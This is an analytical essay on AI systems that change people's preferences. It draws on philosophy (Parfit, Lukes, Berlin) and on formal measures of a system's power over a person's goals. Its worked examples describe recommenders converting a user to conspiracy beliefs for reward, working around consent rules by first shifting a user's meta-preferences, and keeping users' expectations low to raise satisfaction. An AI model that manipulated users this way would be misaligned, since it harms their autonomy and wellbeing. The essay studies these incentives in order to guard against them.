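The poet example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though Parfit's version is different. He imagines someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later lost the desire. Few people would say that this old wish still gives him a reason to write poems after he changes his mind. Parfit uses the example against theories that give future desires the same weight as present ones, because if the date of a desire doesn't matter, past desires should count too.

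This is an argument against serving someone's initial preferences for the rest of their life. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless see initial reward as the counterpart of the present-aim theory, another view Parfit discusses, on which people should act on the aims they have now. The match is closest if the system makes a new plan at every step, using the person's current preferences as the initial ones. The believer who drifts back is then safe, because the system goes by his new scores. Derek does less well, because his assistant encourages him while he is ambitious, stops once he hates being a poet, and starts again when his ambition returns.

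In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise. A person deciding what to do should take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Because a fixed mixture of reward functions is itself a reward function, this most resembles a privileged reward. If the believer gets weight w and the unconverted Bob gets 1 − w, each showing of the content changes the weighted total by

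200w − 110(1 − w) = 310w − 110

The system therefore converts Bob if w is above 11/31, or about 0.35. Someone who wants it to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana can give the changed self a weight below 0.35 in his case and above 0.35 in hers. This flexibility is an advantage over a rule that treats the two alike, but the moral judgment now lies entirely in the choice of weights, which the theory leaves to the person deciding.

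Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant advance but have two reservations. If people reconsider the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. It's also unclear how to separate the weights from the utilities. When the unconverted Bob scores the content at −100 even for times when he would enjoy it, he may already have taken his later happiness into account and decided that it counts for little. Averaging his score with the believer's would then count that happiness twice.

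L. A. Paul's argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014) casts doubt on whether the first self can supply such scores. People can't know what some experiences, such as having a child, are like until they have them, and these experiences may change what they care about. Paul argues that people therefore can't judge beforehand what the later life would be worth to them, so they have no ordinary rational basis for choosing it. The DR-MDP assumes they can make this judgment. However, the objection applies less to Bob than to a prospective parent, because Bob can refuse to become a believer on the grounds that he thinks the content is false, without knowing how it feels to believe it.

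If people need experience to make an informed judgment, final reward looks more attractive. Paul took this direction with Cass Sunstein in a 2019 paper on nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without restricting them. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein call a nudge legitimate if people judge afterward that it left them better off. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing the standards people use to judge it, and asked for their agreement both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends his condition from single nudges to whole policies.

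Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have. A student may take a music course to learn to love music that still bores her. She has some idea of why it's worth loving, but expects to understand fully only once she loves it. Carroll and colleagues group Callard with Paul among those who deny that a decision to change oneself can have a rational basis. But Callard argues that people can acquire values rationally through gradual effort, even though no single decision explains the change.

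The closest objective is a privileged reward based on the preferences the aspirant is working toward. But the formula doesn't represent whose project the change is. Every number in the model is the same whether Diana hired the trainer because she hopes to come to enjoy exercise or her employer installed it. The nudges help her with something she has started only in the first case.

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) treats the process of change as the central issue. It argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that a system should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. The objective closest to this view is constrained real-time reward, which also judges a policy by how it affects the course of someone's preferences. But it rules out every change the system would cause, including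 legitimate ones, so it meets the first requirement and fails the second. Lock-in under initial reward also fails the second.

Ammann suggests judging the legitimacy of a change by how much people determine it for themselves. This distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's if she hired her own trainer, but it helps less with Alice's, because she made both of her conflicting requests about fast food herself and the assistant can't honor one without overriding the other.

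The same problem arises when nobody has tried to persuade anyone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which judgments a system should follow when people's moral preferences shift over time. If someone's later answers reflect well-formed preferences, the system should take the change into account. If the person had stopped considering all the available information, it may be right to ignore the change. Designers therefore need to know why the answers changed, which they can't determine from the answers alone.

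### Preferences about one's own preferences

A designer could also ask people how they want to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call a preference about one's own preferences a "meta-preference". For example, people with sexist or racist instincts may wish they didn't have them. People also have "preference-change preferences", which are about how a change happens. Someone might be glad to lose an interest in politics by getting bored with it, but furious to lose it through subliminal messages.

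*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) uses this idea to criticize the main technical remedies, including the penalty on preference shifts and the path-specific objective. These remedies treat influence as something to remove, but people welcome some influence. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. He would be better off with a recommender that changed his taste than with one that preserved it. In their view, causal analysis can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, so the system has to learn what people want to want.

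A model that included meta-preferences could treat Bob and Diana differently, because Bob doesn't want to become a believer, while Diana may well want to become someone who enjoys exercise. The DR-MDP can't represent such wishes directly, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting its reward functions score preference changes could help capture autonomy and legitimate influence.

Adding a score may not be enough, though. Suppose converting Bob against his wish not to change incurs a single loss of m points. Over H steps, conversion earns 90H − 200 more real-time reward than inaction, so m must exceed 700 to protect him over ten steps and 8,800 over a hundred. A long enough horizon therefore outweighs any fixed loss. Treating his wish as a veto would protect him at every horizon.

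A veto for meta-preferences can be too strong because, as Franklin and colleagues warn, a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man who loves trashy novels and is slightly embarrassed about it probably doesn't want a recommender to change his taste. Franklin and colleagues also reject the idea that everyone's real preferences are those they would have after calm, informed reflection. Some people feel that the more emotional parts of life show what they truly want, and Franklin and colleagues argue that the choice between these views is itself a meta-preference. A designer who gives calm, informed preferences priority in the reward therefore makes that choice for the user.

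Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change someone's preferences and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people before they watch. As they note, film ratings describe a film's content, not its effect on the viewer. A recommender would need to predict the effect on each person, and the available methods have passed tests of this only in simulation. If Paul is right, people also can't fully know what they are agreeing to when the change is large.

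### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran turn the idea of a veto into a set of constraints. In their model, a person has a preference state with several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Beliefs are a separate part of the state. Designers set the structure of the interaction, such as how an app frames its options, and this structure influences how the state changes. The system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five conditions:

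- **Inner coherence:** the total conflict between the person's layers of preference stays below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their preferences at the end, stays below a limit.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences do not grow, on average.
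- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, a term they borrow from Franklin and colleagues. The conditions are rules that a designer imposes on a system for all its users, whereas Franklin and colleagues use the term for something a particular person has.

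Bounded influence has the most detailed formula. For a distance measure d, the shift at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

which compares the person's expected preference state under the system's policy π with that under the baseline π₀. There are two limits. The shifts added up over all steps must not exceed a budget B, and the shift at each step must not exceed δ_max.

The formula uses δ_max to limit Δ, the distance between preferences and their baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on how fast preferences may change. Suppose δ_max is 0.1 and B is 1, and a system raises a viewer's liking for documentaries by 0.02 per step compared with the baseline. After five steps the difference is 0.1, and the system has to stop, even though each change was small. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each step with the one before.

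The budget has a similar problem. Because it is fixed, any lasting change, however small, eventually uses it up. The shifts in the first five steps add up to 0.3. If the viewer goes on liking documentaries, each further step adds 0.1, so the total reaches 1 at step 12 and exceeds it at step 13. The system has changed nothing since step 5, but to stay within the budget it would have to start undoing a taste the viewer enjoys.

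Both limits also apply to averages. Suppose political views run from −1 to 1 and a viewer would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that pushes the viewer to −1 or 1 with equal probability leaves the average at 0, so it satisfies both limits even though it is certain to radicalize the viewer. Averaging the distances from the baseline, instead of measuring the distance between the averages, would fix this problem.

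Of the other conditions, reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because once he believes the conspiracy he is happy with how things went. Inner coherence might even work against Alice, because her craving conflicts with her resolution and an assistant could end the conflict by talking her out of either one. Epistemic integrity does better, because it distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's without relying on either person's opinion. If the conspiracy content is false, showing it to Bob adds to his errors, while the trainer tells Diana nothing untrue. This works because the model records beliefs separately, unlike the original two-state example.

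Kanwal and Tran sketch their proposal but do not test it. They leave open the choice of layers, distance measure, limits and baseline, and they say that their five conditions are not the only correct ones. For a tutoring system, they suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline than no teaching at all. They also acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing path already involves serious harm, such as addiction. The choice of baseline can decide the outcome by itself. If Diana's baseline is a human trainer who would also have gotten her off the couch, the AI trainer is counted as having no influence on her.

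*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes influencing people part of the system's job. It describes an agent that estimates a person's trust, expectations and comfort, and deliberately shapes them to raise the person's satisfaction. For instance, a robot might slow down to win back a user's trust. As with real-time reward, part of the agent's reward depends on the person's state of mind at the time, which creates similar bad incentives. Tsoi and colleagues note that an agent may sometimes please people by exceeding their low expectations. An agent rewarded for raising satisfaction could therefore benefit from keeping expectations low.

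They recognize the danger that an agent able to change someone's state of mind for the better can use the same means to change it for the worse, which they call "influential inseparability." They argue that modeling the influence openly makes safeguards possible, such as a limit on how quickly trust may change, but they leave these to future work. In their one preliminary study, some people were told to steer a robot either competently or incompetently, and observers' ratings of the robot's competence tended to match those instructions (a correlation of 0.69). This shows that a robot's behavior affects what people think of it, but not that it changes their values.

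### Can a system shift these higher standards too?

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might get around meta-preferences by changing them first. Suppose the system may convert Bob only with his consent, and that he would refuse today. One step of milder material, which he scores at −20, would leave him open to a change of outlook. Over ten steps, showing him this material and then converting him with his consent yields −20 − 100 + (8 × 100) = 680. Leaving him alone yields 100, and converting him without asking would yield 800. The consent rule reduces the gain from converting him only from 700 to 580, and it gives the system an incentive to change his meta-preferences.

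Ashton and Franklin note that no one knows how easily this could happen with real people. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without affecting their wish to be healthy. Changing that wish may take something like a chronic illness. But a system that talks with someone every day for years has far more opportunity to change it than a restaurant does.

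In 2001, the economist David George based a theory of welfare on second-order preferences. According to Carroll and colleagues, George answers this worry by arguing that tastes usually change without second-order preferences changing. Even when both change, people can judge the result as long as the two don't change in tandem. This answer fits a smoker who wishes she didn't smoke, because her habit hasn't changed the standard she judges it by, but it doesn't fit Bob, because the content that makes him a believer also makes him glad to be one.

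A designer could protect Bob by recording his meta-preferences at the start and ignoring later changes. This applies initial reward to meta-preferences, so it has the same lock-in problem. If Bob is already a contented believer when the system starts, it will record that he wants to stay one. Using his latest meta-preferences instead would reward the system for changing them, and using those he would have had without the system requires a baseline. Ashton and Franklin allow for preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, but the designer faces the same choice at every level.

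Rules that don't depend on the person's approval avoid this regress. A system can't satisfy epistemic integrity by persuading Bob that false content is true, because the test is whether his beliefs fit the evidence, whatever he thinks of them. But someone else then has to decide what counts as an error and how much influence is too much, and Bob may disagree with those decisions both before and after his conversion.

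## When does a system have power over a person's goals?

People usually notice power when someone resists it. When an employee complains about having to work on Sunday, we can tell that her boss got her to do something she didn't want to do. But Bob the believer watches the conspiracy content gladly and would deny that the system makes him do anything, so any evidence that the system has power over him has to come from something other than his objections.

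### Dahl's test and the missing conflict

Political scientists met this problem long before recommenders existed. Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If B does x with probability p₁ when A acts and p₂ when A does not, the amount of A's power is

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 percent chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's M is the difference between the two, 0.98. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has an M of zero, because they would do so anyway. A father has a negative M if asking his son to stay home and mow the lawn always makes the son go swimming instead.

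This formula doesn't require B to object. If x stands for holding the believer's preferences, a system that always shows Bob the content has an M of 1. Finding p₂ is the hard part, because it describes something that didn't happen.

In *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes (2005; first published 1974) observes that open conflict supplies this comparison "ready-made". If A and B want different things and A prevails, we can assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Dahl and his colleagues therefore studied decisions on which people openly disagreed, and counted who won. That method would detect no power in Bob's case, since he now wants what the system gives him.

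Lukes argues that a test for power that looks only for conflict misses the most effective kind. A can get B to act against B's wishes, but A can also exercise power by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants". The more completely A controlled what B wants, the less conflict there would be, and the less power the test would detect.

### The objection about real interests

In the original essay, Lukes defined an exercise of power as A affecting B in a way that goes against B's interests. If B is content, those interests can't simply be what B now wants, so Lukes appealed to "real interests". Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, had already objected that an analyst who assigns real interests to a group can dismiss its disagreement as false consciousness, and then nothing the group does could prove the analyst wrong.

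Lukes replies that B must identify B's own real interests by choosing with relative autonomy and independently of A's power. Researchers can't always observe such a choice, but they can look for indirect evidence. His best example is Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not do so until 1962. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue from coming up, largely without any action by the company.

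Gary's case is easy because almost nobody prefers to breathe poison, but Bob's is harder. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) reports the common criticism that Lukes defines interests by hypothetical desires, and people can disagree about which hypothetical to use. Without the system, Bob might still have friends who believe the conspiracy, or he might never have thought about it.

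Lukes later withdrew the part of the definition that ties power to harming people's interests. He now calls it a mistake, because people can have power they never exercise, and can use power to advance other people's interests. He still needs the concept of real interests to identify domination, which is only one kind of power.

This correction makes Bob's case easier to analyze. Whether the system has power over his goals depends on what he would want under its different policies. To determine this, we have to know what he would otherwise have wanted, but we don't have to decide whose standards should count in judging whether the system uses that power against him.

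### Influence exercised and power held

The DR-MDP contains that information by construction, because its transition function gives the probability of every preference state under every policy. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how preferences would develop if the system did nothing, so it concerns only what the system does.

A system that could change Bob's preferences at any time but leaves him alone does not influence him, yet his preferences still depend on the system not intervening. Lukes calls equating power with its use the "exercise fallacy". Dahl's essay describes power both as what A can get B to do and as a successful attempt by A to get B to do it.

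In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as uninfluenceable if it would develop the same way under every policy as under inaction. Bob's is influenceable, whatever the system is doing now. This definition only distinguishes systems that hold power over a person's goals from those that don't. A system that can raise the probability of a new preference by a thousandth falls in the same category as one that can guarantee it, so comparing systems requires a measure of degree.

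### Three ways to measure it

Suppose a student would have a 0.2 chance of ending the school year wanting to become a nurse if they didn't use a video recommender. The recommender could set that chance anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 through the videos it chooses. Its current choices make the chance 0.3.

**Distance** measures how far the current policy π has moved the person from the baseline policy π₀:

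D = ½ Σ_θ |P(θₜ = θ | π) − P(θₜ = θ | π₀)|

Here D is |0.3 − 0.2| = 0.1. With two possible outcomes, D is the absolute value of Dahl's published M. The sum extends this to any number of preference states, using a standard statistical distance. Because D compares whole distributions, it equals 1 for a system that pushes a moderate viewer to a random political extreme. Kanwal and Tran's limits on averages do not detect this change.

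**Range** measures the largest difference the system could make by switching between any two of its available policies, π and π′:

R = max over π, π′ of ½ Σ_θ |P(θₜ = θ | π) − P(θₜ = θ | π′)|

For the recommender, R is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the baseline is one of the available policies, D can never exceed R.

The range in this form is an adaptation, not a published measure, but it is similar to the measure in *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) of a firm's ability to change the people who use its platform. For each action the firm could take, that measure averages how much each person's data would change compared with the present. The firm's power is the largest of these averages. The data could be hours spent watching some type of video, or a measure of what the person wants.

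Performative power measures change from the present situation, so it depends on the firm's current policy. If nursing videos never put anyone off nursing, the recommender's performative power is 0.6 now, because it could raise the chance from 0.3 to 0.9. If the current chance were 0.5, its performative power would be 0.4, but it could still do exactly the same things, so the range would still be 0.8.

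Performative power also measures effects person by person, which can reveal changes that group totals hide. Suppose 20 students in a group of 100 would want to become nurses without the recommender. If the recommender leads all 20 to drop that goal and 20 others to adopt it, the group's distribution stays the same, so D for the group is zero even though 40 students' goals have changed. Computing D for each student and averaging would reveal these changes, if we could find out what each student would have wanted without the recommender.

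**Capacity** measures how much the choice of policy determines the person's later preference state:

C = max over q of I(π; θₜ)

The mutual information I(π; θₜ) is the average reduction in uncertainty about θₜ from learning which policy the system used. The distribution q gives the probability of each policy. In the example, the best q assigns equal probability to the two policies that give the student a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of ending up with the goal. If we don't know which policy was used, the student is equally likely to end up with or without the goal, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the policy changes this to a 90–10 split, which leaves 0.47 bits. C is therefore about 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

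The coin flip is used only to calculate the score. C derives from empowerment, which is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its own sensors later detect. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, notes that the action distribution that achieves this capacity differs from the one that governs the agent's behavior. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a paper on designing opponents for computer games, "transfer empowerment" is the capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) instead uses the capacity from one agent's actions to the other agent's later action.

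Neither version measures power over goals. A recommender that can show any of 1,000 videos has almost 10 bits of capacity to affect what a viewer sees next, even if the viewer's goals never change. A platform that can lock someone's account has power over what they do, but may not change what they want. Ending the channel at θ excludes both effects, but this is also an adaptation of the published measures.

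The inputs to C are whole policies, including those that respond to what the person does. This matters for chatbots, which can try one argument, see how the user reacts and then try another. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes a similar choice for its own measure of a person's influence, and notes that this makes the capacity at least as high as it would be with fixed sequences of actions.

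### Where range and capacity disagree

A system that can give someone either of two goals with certainty has a range of 1, and so does a system that can give them any of eight. But their capacities are 1 bit and 3 bits, so capacity is more informative than range when there are many possible goals.

The two measures can also disagree about a single goal. A system that can set the chance of that goal anywhere from 0 to 0.4 has the same range as one that can set it from 0.3 to 0.7, but the first system's capacity is about 0.25 bits instead of 0.12 because it can rule the goal out altogether. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, describes an older definition of power as the ability to restrict what can happen, which would favor this result.

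Bits are harder to interpret, though, because channel capacity originally measured how much information someone could send reliably over many uses of a noisy line, and a student's career plans aren't used to send messages. For a single goal, the range is more directly useful because it is the largest change in probability that the system could cause.

None of the three measures depends on how important a change is. In the formulas above, coming to want a different career counts the same as coming to prefer a different brand of soap. Lukes points out that a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can't, even if the second judge has a wider choice of lesser sentences. He concludes that comparisons of overall power always involve value judgments. A designer could replace D with a distance that gives more weight to more important changes, but would then have to decide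 which changes are more important.

A system's measured power also depends on when it is measured. A system that can show someone a sad film may have considerable power over their mood for an hour but none a week later. Since θ includes moods, measuring immediately could greatly overstate the system's power over lasting goals.

### A teacher, an advertiser and an idle system

Suppose a teacher raises each student's chance of wanting to become a nurse to 0.6, and could have lowered it to 0.1 by being discouraging. A hospital can run an advertisement that raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.23. A second recommender has the same abilities as the first but leaves the chance at 0.2. The numbers are invented, and each row gives the effect on one person:

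| Who could change the goal | Current chance | Possible chances | Distance | Range | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recommender | 0.30 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Advertiser | 0.23 | 0.20 or 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Idle recommender | 0.20 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The teacher has changed the student's goals the most, but the recommenders could change a person's goals more. A rule that limited only how far goals move would restrict the teacher but not the idle recommender.

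Most people would worry less about the teacher, partly because she may persuade students by giving them reasons. Lukes is torn about whether rational persuasion is power at all. The teacher causes students to want something new, but they accept her reasons for themselves, so the change seems to be due to the reasons. The measures can't distinguish rational persuasion from other influence when applied to only one goal and one result. But a teacher who uses only good arguments can lead students only toward goals that have good arguments behind them. A system that also uses flattery or false claims can lead people toward more goals, so it should have a wider range when measured across many goals. This distinction is imperfect because a teacher can steer students by choosing which good arguments to mention.

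In the table, the advertiser has almost no power over each person, but an advertisement may reach a million people. It would then give the goal to 30,000 more of them, compared with 10 more in the teacher's class of 25. Dahl found no satisfactory way to combine the size of an effect with the number of people affected. For example, he could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding how to compare the two cases.

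Personalization also matters more when the audience is large. If the hospital can only show the advertisement to everyone or to no one, its choice has at most 1 bit of capacity, however large the audience. If it can decide separately for each of a million people, and they don't affect one another, the capacities add up to about 960 bits. In a theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues likewise find that a monopolist has the most performative power when it can tailor its decisions to individuals.

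### Which alternatives count?

The idle recommender has a distance of zero because inaction is the baseline. But inaction can have consequences, as US Steel's silence apparently did in Gary. A feed also has to show something, so it may have no clear equivalent of inaction. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If the first recommender were compared with a feed that produced a chance of 0.3, its distance would fall from 0.1 to zero.

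Range and capacity avoid this problem because they don't use a baseline, but they depend on which policies count as available. A deployed recommender may run a fixed program. On a strict reading, it then has only one policy, so its range is zero. The company that can retrain it has a wider range, and is also the clearer candidate for having power if we follow Lukes in attributing power only to agents. We must still decide whether to count policies that are illegal or that no current training method would find.

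No experiment can test every policy, but any experiment that compares two policies gives a lower bound on the range, apart from sampling error. Gauthier and colleagues switched users to X's algorithmic feed and found a 4.7-point shift in political priorities, so the platform's range for that outcome was at least about 0.047 for those users. Hardt and colleagues propose a similar method for performative power, based on the known effects of an item's position on the page. Those effects are on what people consume, so they provide little evidence about what people want.

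*Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that investigators can use performative power to ask what a platform could plausibly cause, or to measure the effect of something it has already done. When applied to goals, the first use is closer to range and the second to distance.

All of these measures can fail when several systems push a person's goals in the same direction. Suppose a student uses two video apps. Her chance of wanting to become a nurse is 0.2 with neither app and 0.9 with one or both. Switching off either app changes nothing while the other is running, so each has a distance of zero, and neither has any range or capacity of its own. Yet together they have raised the chance by 0.7. Lukes describes the same problem for power in general. If two people each do enough to change what a third person does, both have exercised power in one sense, although neither made a difference given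 what the other did.

One of Hardt and colleagues' main results is that, in their model, competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce each firm's performative power to zero, because people can leave a firm that asks too much of them. This is good news if people can leave for something different. But a regulator who measured each app separately could also find zero performative power when every app steers people toward the same goal.

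### Does the change have to serve the system's objective?

Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects. By that standard, a recommender that changes people's goals only as a side effect has no power over them. Dahl's M doesn't depend on what A intends, so the father whose son goes swimming has a kind of power, even if it is useless to him.

Lukes takes a position between the two, counting unintended effects as power if the people responsible could have foreseen them. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if it doesn't know of the danger, because it could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Companies that run recommenders can test how their systems change people's attitudes, as the experiments on X show, so they can't easily claim that such effects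 are unforeseeable.

A system's objective can make it worthwhile to use power over a person's goals, but it doesn't determine how much power the system has. Suppose students who want to become nurses click on 10 videos a week and other students click on 4. A student's expected weekly clicks are 4 + 6p, where p is the chance that the student wants to become a nurse. A recommender that maximizes clicks gains by raising p from 0.2 to 0.9, because expected clicks rise from 5.2 to 9.4. If both groups clicked on 4 videos, the recommender would gain nothing by changing anyone's goal, but its range would still be 0.8.

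Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering people instead of learning from the data it has, provided its losses don't change too sharply with the data. The reverse doesn't follow, because a firm may have a great deal of power but gain nothing by using it.

Benefiting from a change in a person's goals doesn't show that a system has power over them either. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses a proposal to separate power from luck, which lets some people get what they want without trying. If a popular television drama makes students want to become nurses, a recommender paid by the click will earn more without having influenced anyone.

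A system's objective still helps predict whether it will use its power, but objectives can change much faster than abilities. If the hospital bought the idle recommender and started rewarding it for each new applicant, the recommender would have the same range as the day before, but using that range could now increase its reward.

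## Does a person keep power when their goals are changed to fit what they can get?

Range and capacity describe what a system could do to a person's goals. The simplest way to measure the person's own power is by their chance of getting what they want. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a review of how economists measure freedom of choice, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher although she would rather have been a civil engineer. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of becoming an engineer if she tries, and is certain to become a teacher if she tries that instead. A careers website could increase her power on this measure by helping her into engineering. It could also do so by getting her to want to teach, which would raise her chance of getting what she wants from 10 to 100 percent without enabling her to do anything she couldn't do before.

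Foster distinguishes changing someone's preferences from two other kinds of interference. Jill's society might remove engineering from her options because it thinks the work unsuitable for women, or an official might choose a career for her. In either case, Jill could still complain that she wanted to be an engineer, but she would have nothing to complain about if someone had changed her preferences.

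### Freedom through wanting less

Philosophers know this puzzle as a problem about freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) compares giving up every desire one can't satisfy to escaping the pain of a wounded leg by cutting it off instead of healing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* adds that if people were free whenever nothing stopped them from satisfying their desires, a perfectly contented slave would be free. Some ascetics and Stoics accept that people can free themselves by giving up desires. But people often give up desires because they are oppressed, and brainwashing can have the same effect. Many philosophers therefore say that people are free only if nobody prevents them from doing whatever they *might* want to do, including things they don't want to do now.

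Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that a person comes to hold because it fits the options open to them. He distinguishes it from deliberate self-discipline, as when a monk trains himself to want less, because the fox doesn't notice why his preference changes. The theory of chosen preferences is a formal model of something similar, in which even a very rigid Bob converts if his feed contains only conspiracy content.

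The economist Amartya Sen has applied the point to poverty. People who have long lived with deprivation often learn to want little, so their reported satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. Sen judges their lives by their capabilities, which Foster describes as the real freedom to achieve what they "value and have reason to value".

In a 2011 article on Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a prisoner can't make himself free by coming to like prison, so freedom requires open doors, including doors he doesn't want to go through. Pettit argues that the prisoner also can't make himself free by charming the guard into leaving the doors open. He concludes that people are free only if nobody has the power to close the doors at will.

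### Ranking options without preferences

If a person's current wants cause the trouble, an obvious response is to leave them out. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, with no information about preferences. As Foster presents them, their three axioms are:

- **Anonymity:** any set with only one option offers as much freedom as any other set with only one.
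- **Strict monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

These axioms leave only one possible ranking, which orders sets by size. {teacher} and {engineer} rank equally by anonymity, so {teacher, nurse} and {engineer, nurse} rank equally by independence. Likewise, {nurse} and {lawyer} rank equally, so {engineer, nurse} and {engineer, lawyer} do too. Therefore {teacher, nurse} and {engineer, lawyer} rank equally, and the same steps show that any two sets of the same size do. Strict monotonicity then puts larger sets above smaller ones.

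Pattanaik and Xu themselves call their ranking a "naive principle of simply counting" the options. It implies that six call-center jobs that differ only in their shifts offer more freedom than five professions. Foster traces this result mainly to the anonymity axiom. Even if the other two axioms are weakened, the only rankings left are counting, counting up to some limit, and treating all sets as equal.

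Using preferences would solve this problem but bring back the puzzle. Economists usually value a set of options by the best option in it. Once Jill likes teaching best, a set containing only teaching is worth as much to her as a set with every career.

Foster also considers a compromise that uses all the preferences Jill might turn out to have when she chooses. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every one of those preferences. Her society then gains nothing by changing which of them she holds. But someone has to decide which preferences to include. If only one is included, the comparison again depends only on each set's best option. If every possible ordering is included, the method can compare two sets only when one contains the other, and the larger set then offers more freedom. Kenneth Arrow's version ranks all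 sets by giving each preference a probability, and if every ordering is equally likely, it can reduce to counting the options in each set.

### Power over every possible goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply a similar idea to AI. They propose that AI systems should try to increase people's power, and measure a person's power by how many possible goals that person could attain, whatever goals the person now holds. The system doesn't estimate anyone's actual goals, because those goals change and behavior doesn't reliably reveal them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revise this measure and derive most of it from axioms.

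A goal g is a set of states of the world that would satisfy it. The person's capability C_g is 1 if the world is already in one of those states, and 0 if everything ends without reaching one. Otherwise, it is

C_g(s) = γ E[C_g(s′)]

where s is the present state, s′ is the next one, and γ is slightly below 1. C_g is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. The expectation assumes that the person is trying to attain g, with ordinary human habits and mistakes, while the system follows its own policy. Jill's capability for nursing is her chance of becoming a nurse if she tried, whether or not she wants to.

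The person's power, in bits, combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g²

Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty and negligible delay has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If every goal is either certain or impossible, I ranks situations by the number of attainable goals, as Pattanaik and Xu do.

The axioms narrow down the formula step by step:

| Assumption | What follows |
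|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the capabilities matter, raising any of them raises I, a goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing | I depends on a sum of f(C_g) over all goals, for some increasing function f |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | f curves upward, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses |
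| Reducing all capabilities by the same percentage doesn't change which situation ranks higher | f(C) is proportional to C to the power ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| If a person faces two independent situations, the powers add up | I is a logarithm of the sum |

The axioms do not fix the exponent ζ, so Heitzig and Potham choose 2 by an argument from symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Someone who can bring about any of them has 2 bits, and someone who always gets the same outcome has 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, I is log₂(4 × 0.25^ζ), or 2 − 2ζ. Setting ζ to 2 makes this −2, so an outcome left entirely to chance scores as far below zero as full control scores above it. This symmetry isn't evidence about how much people value reliability.

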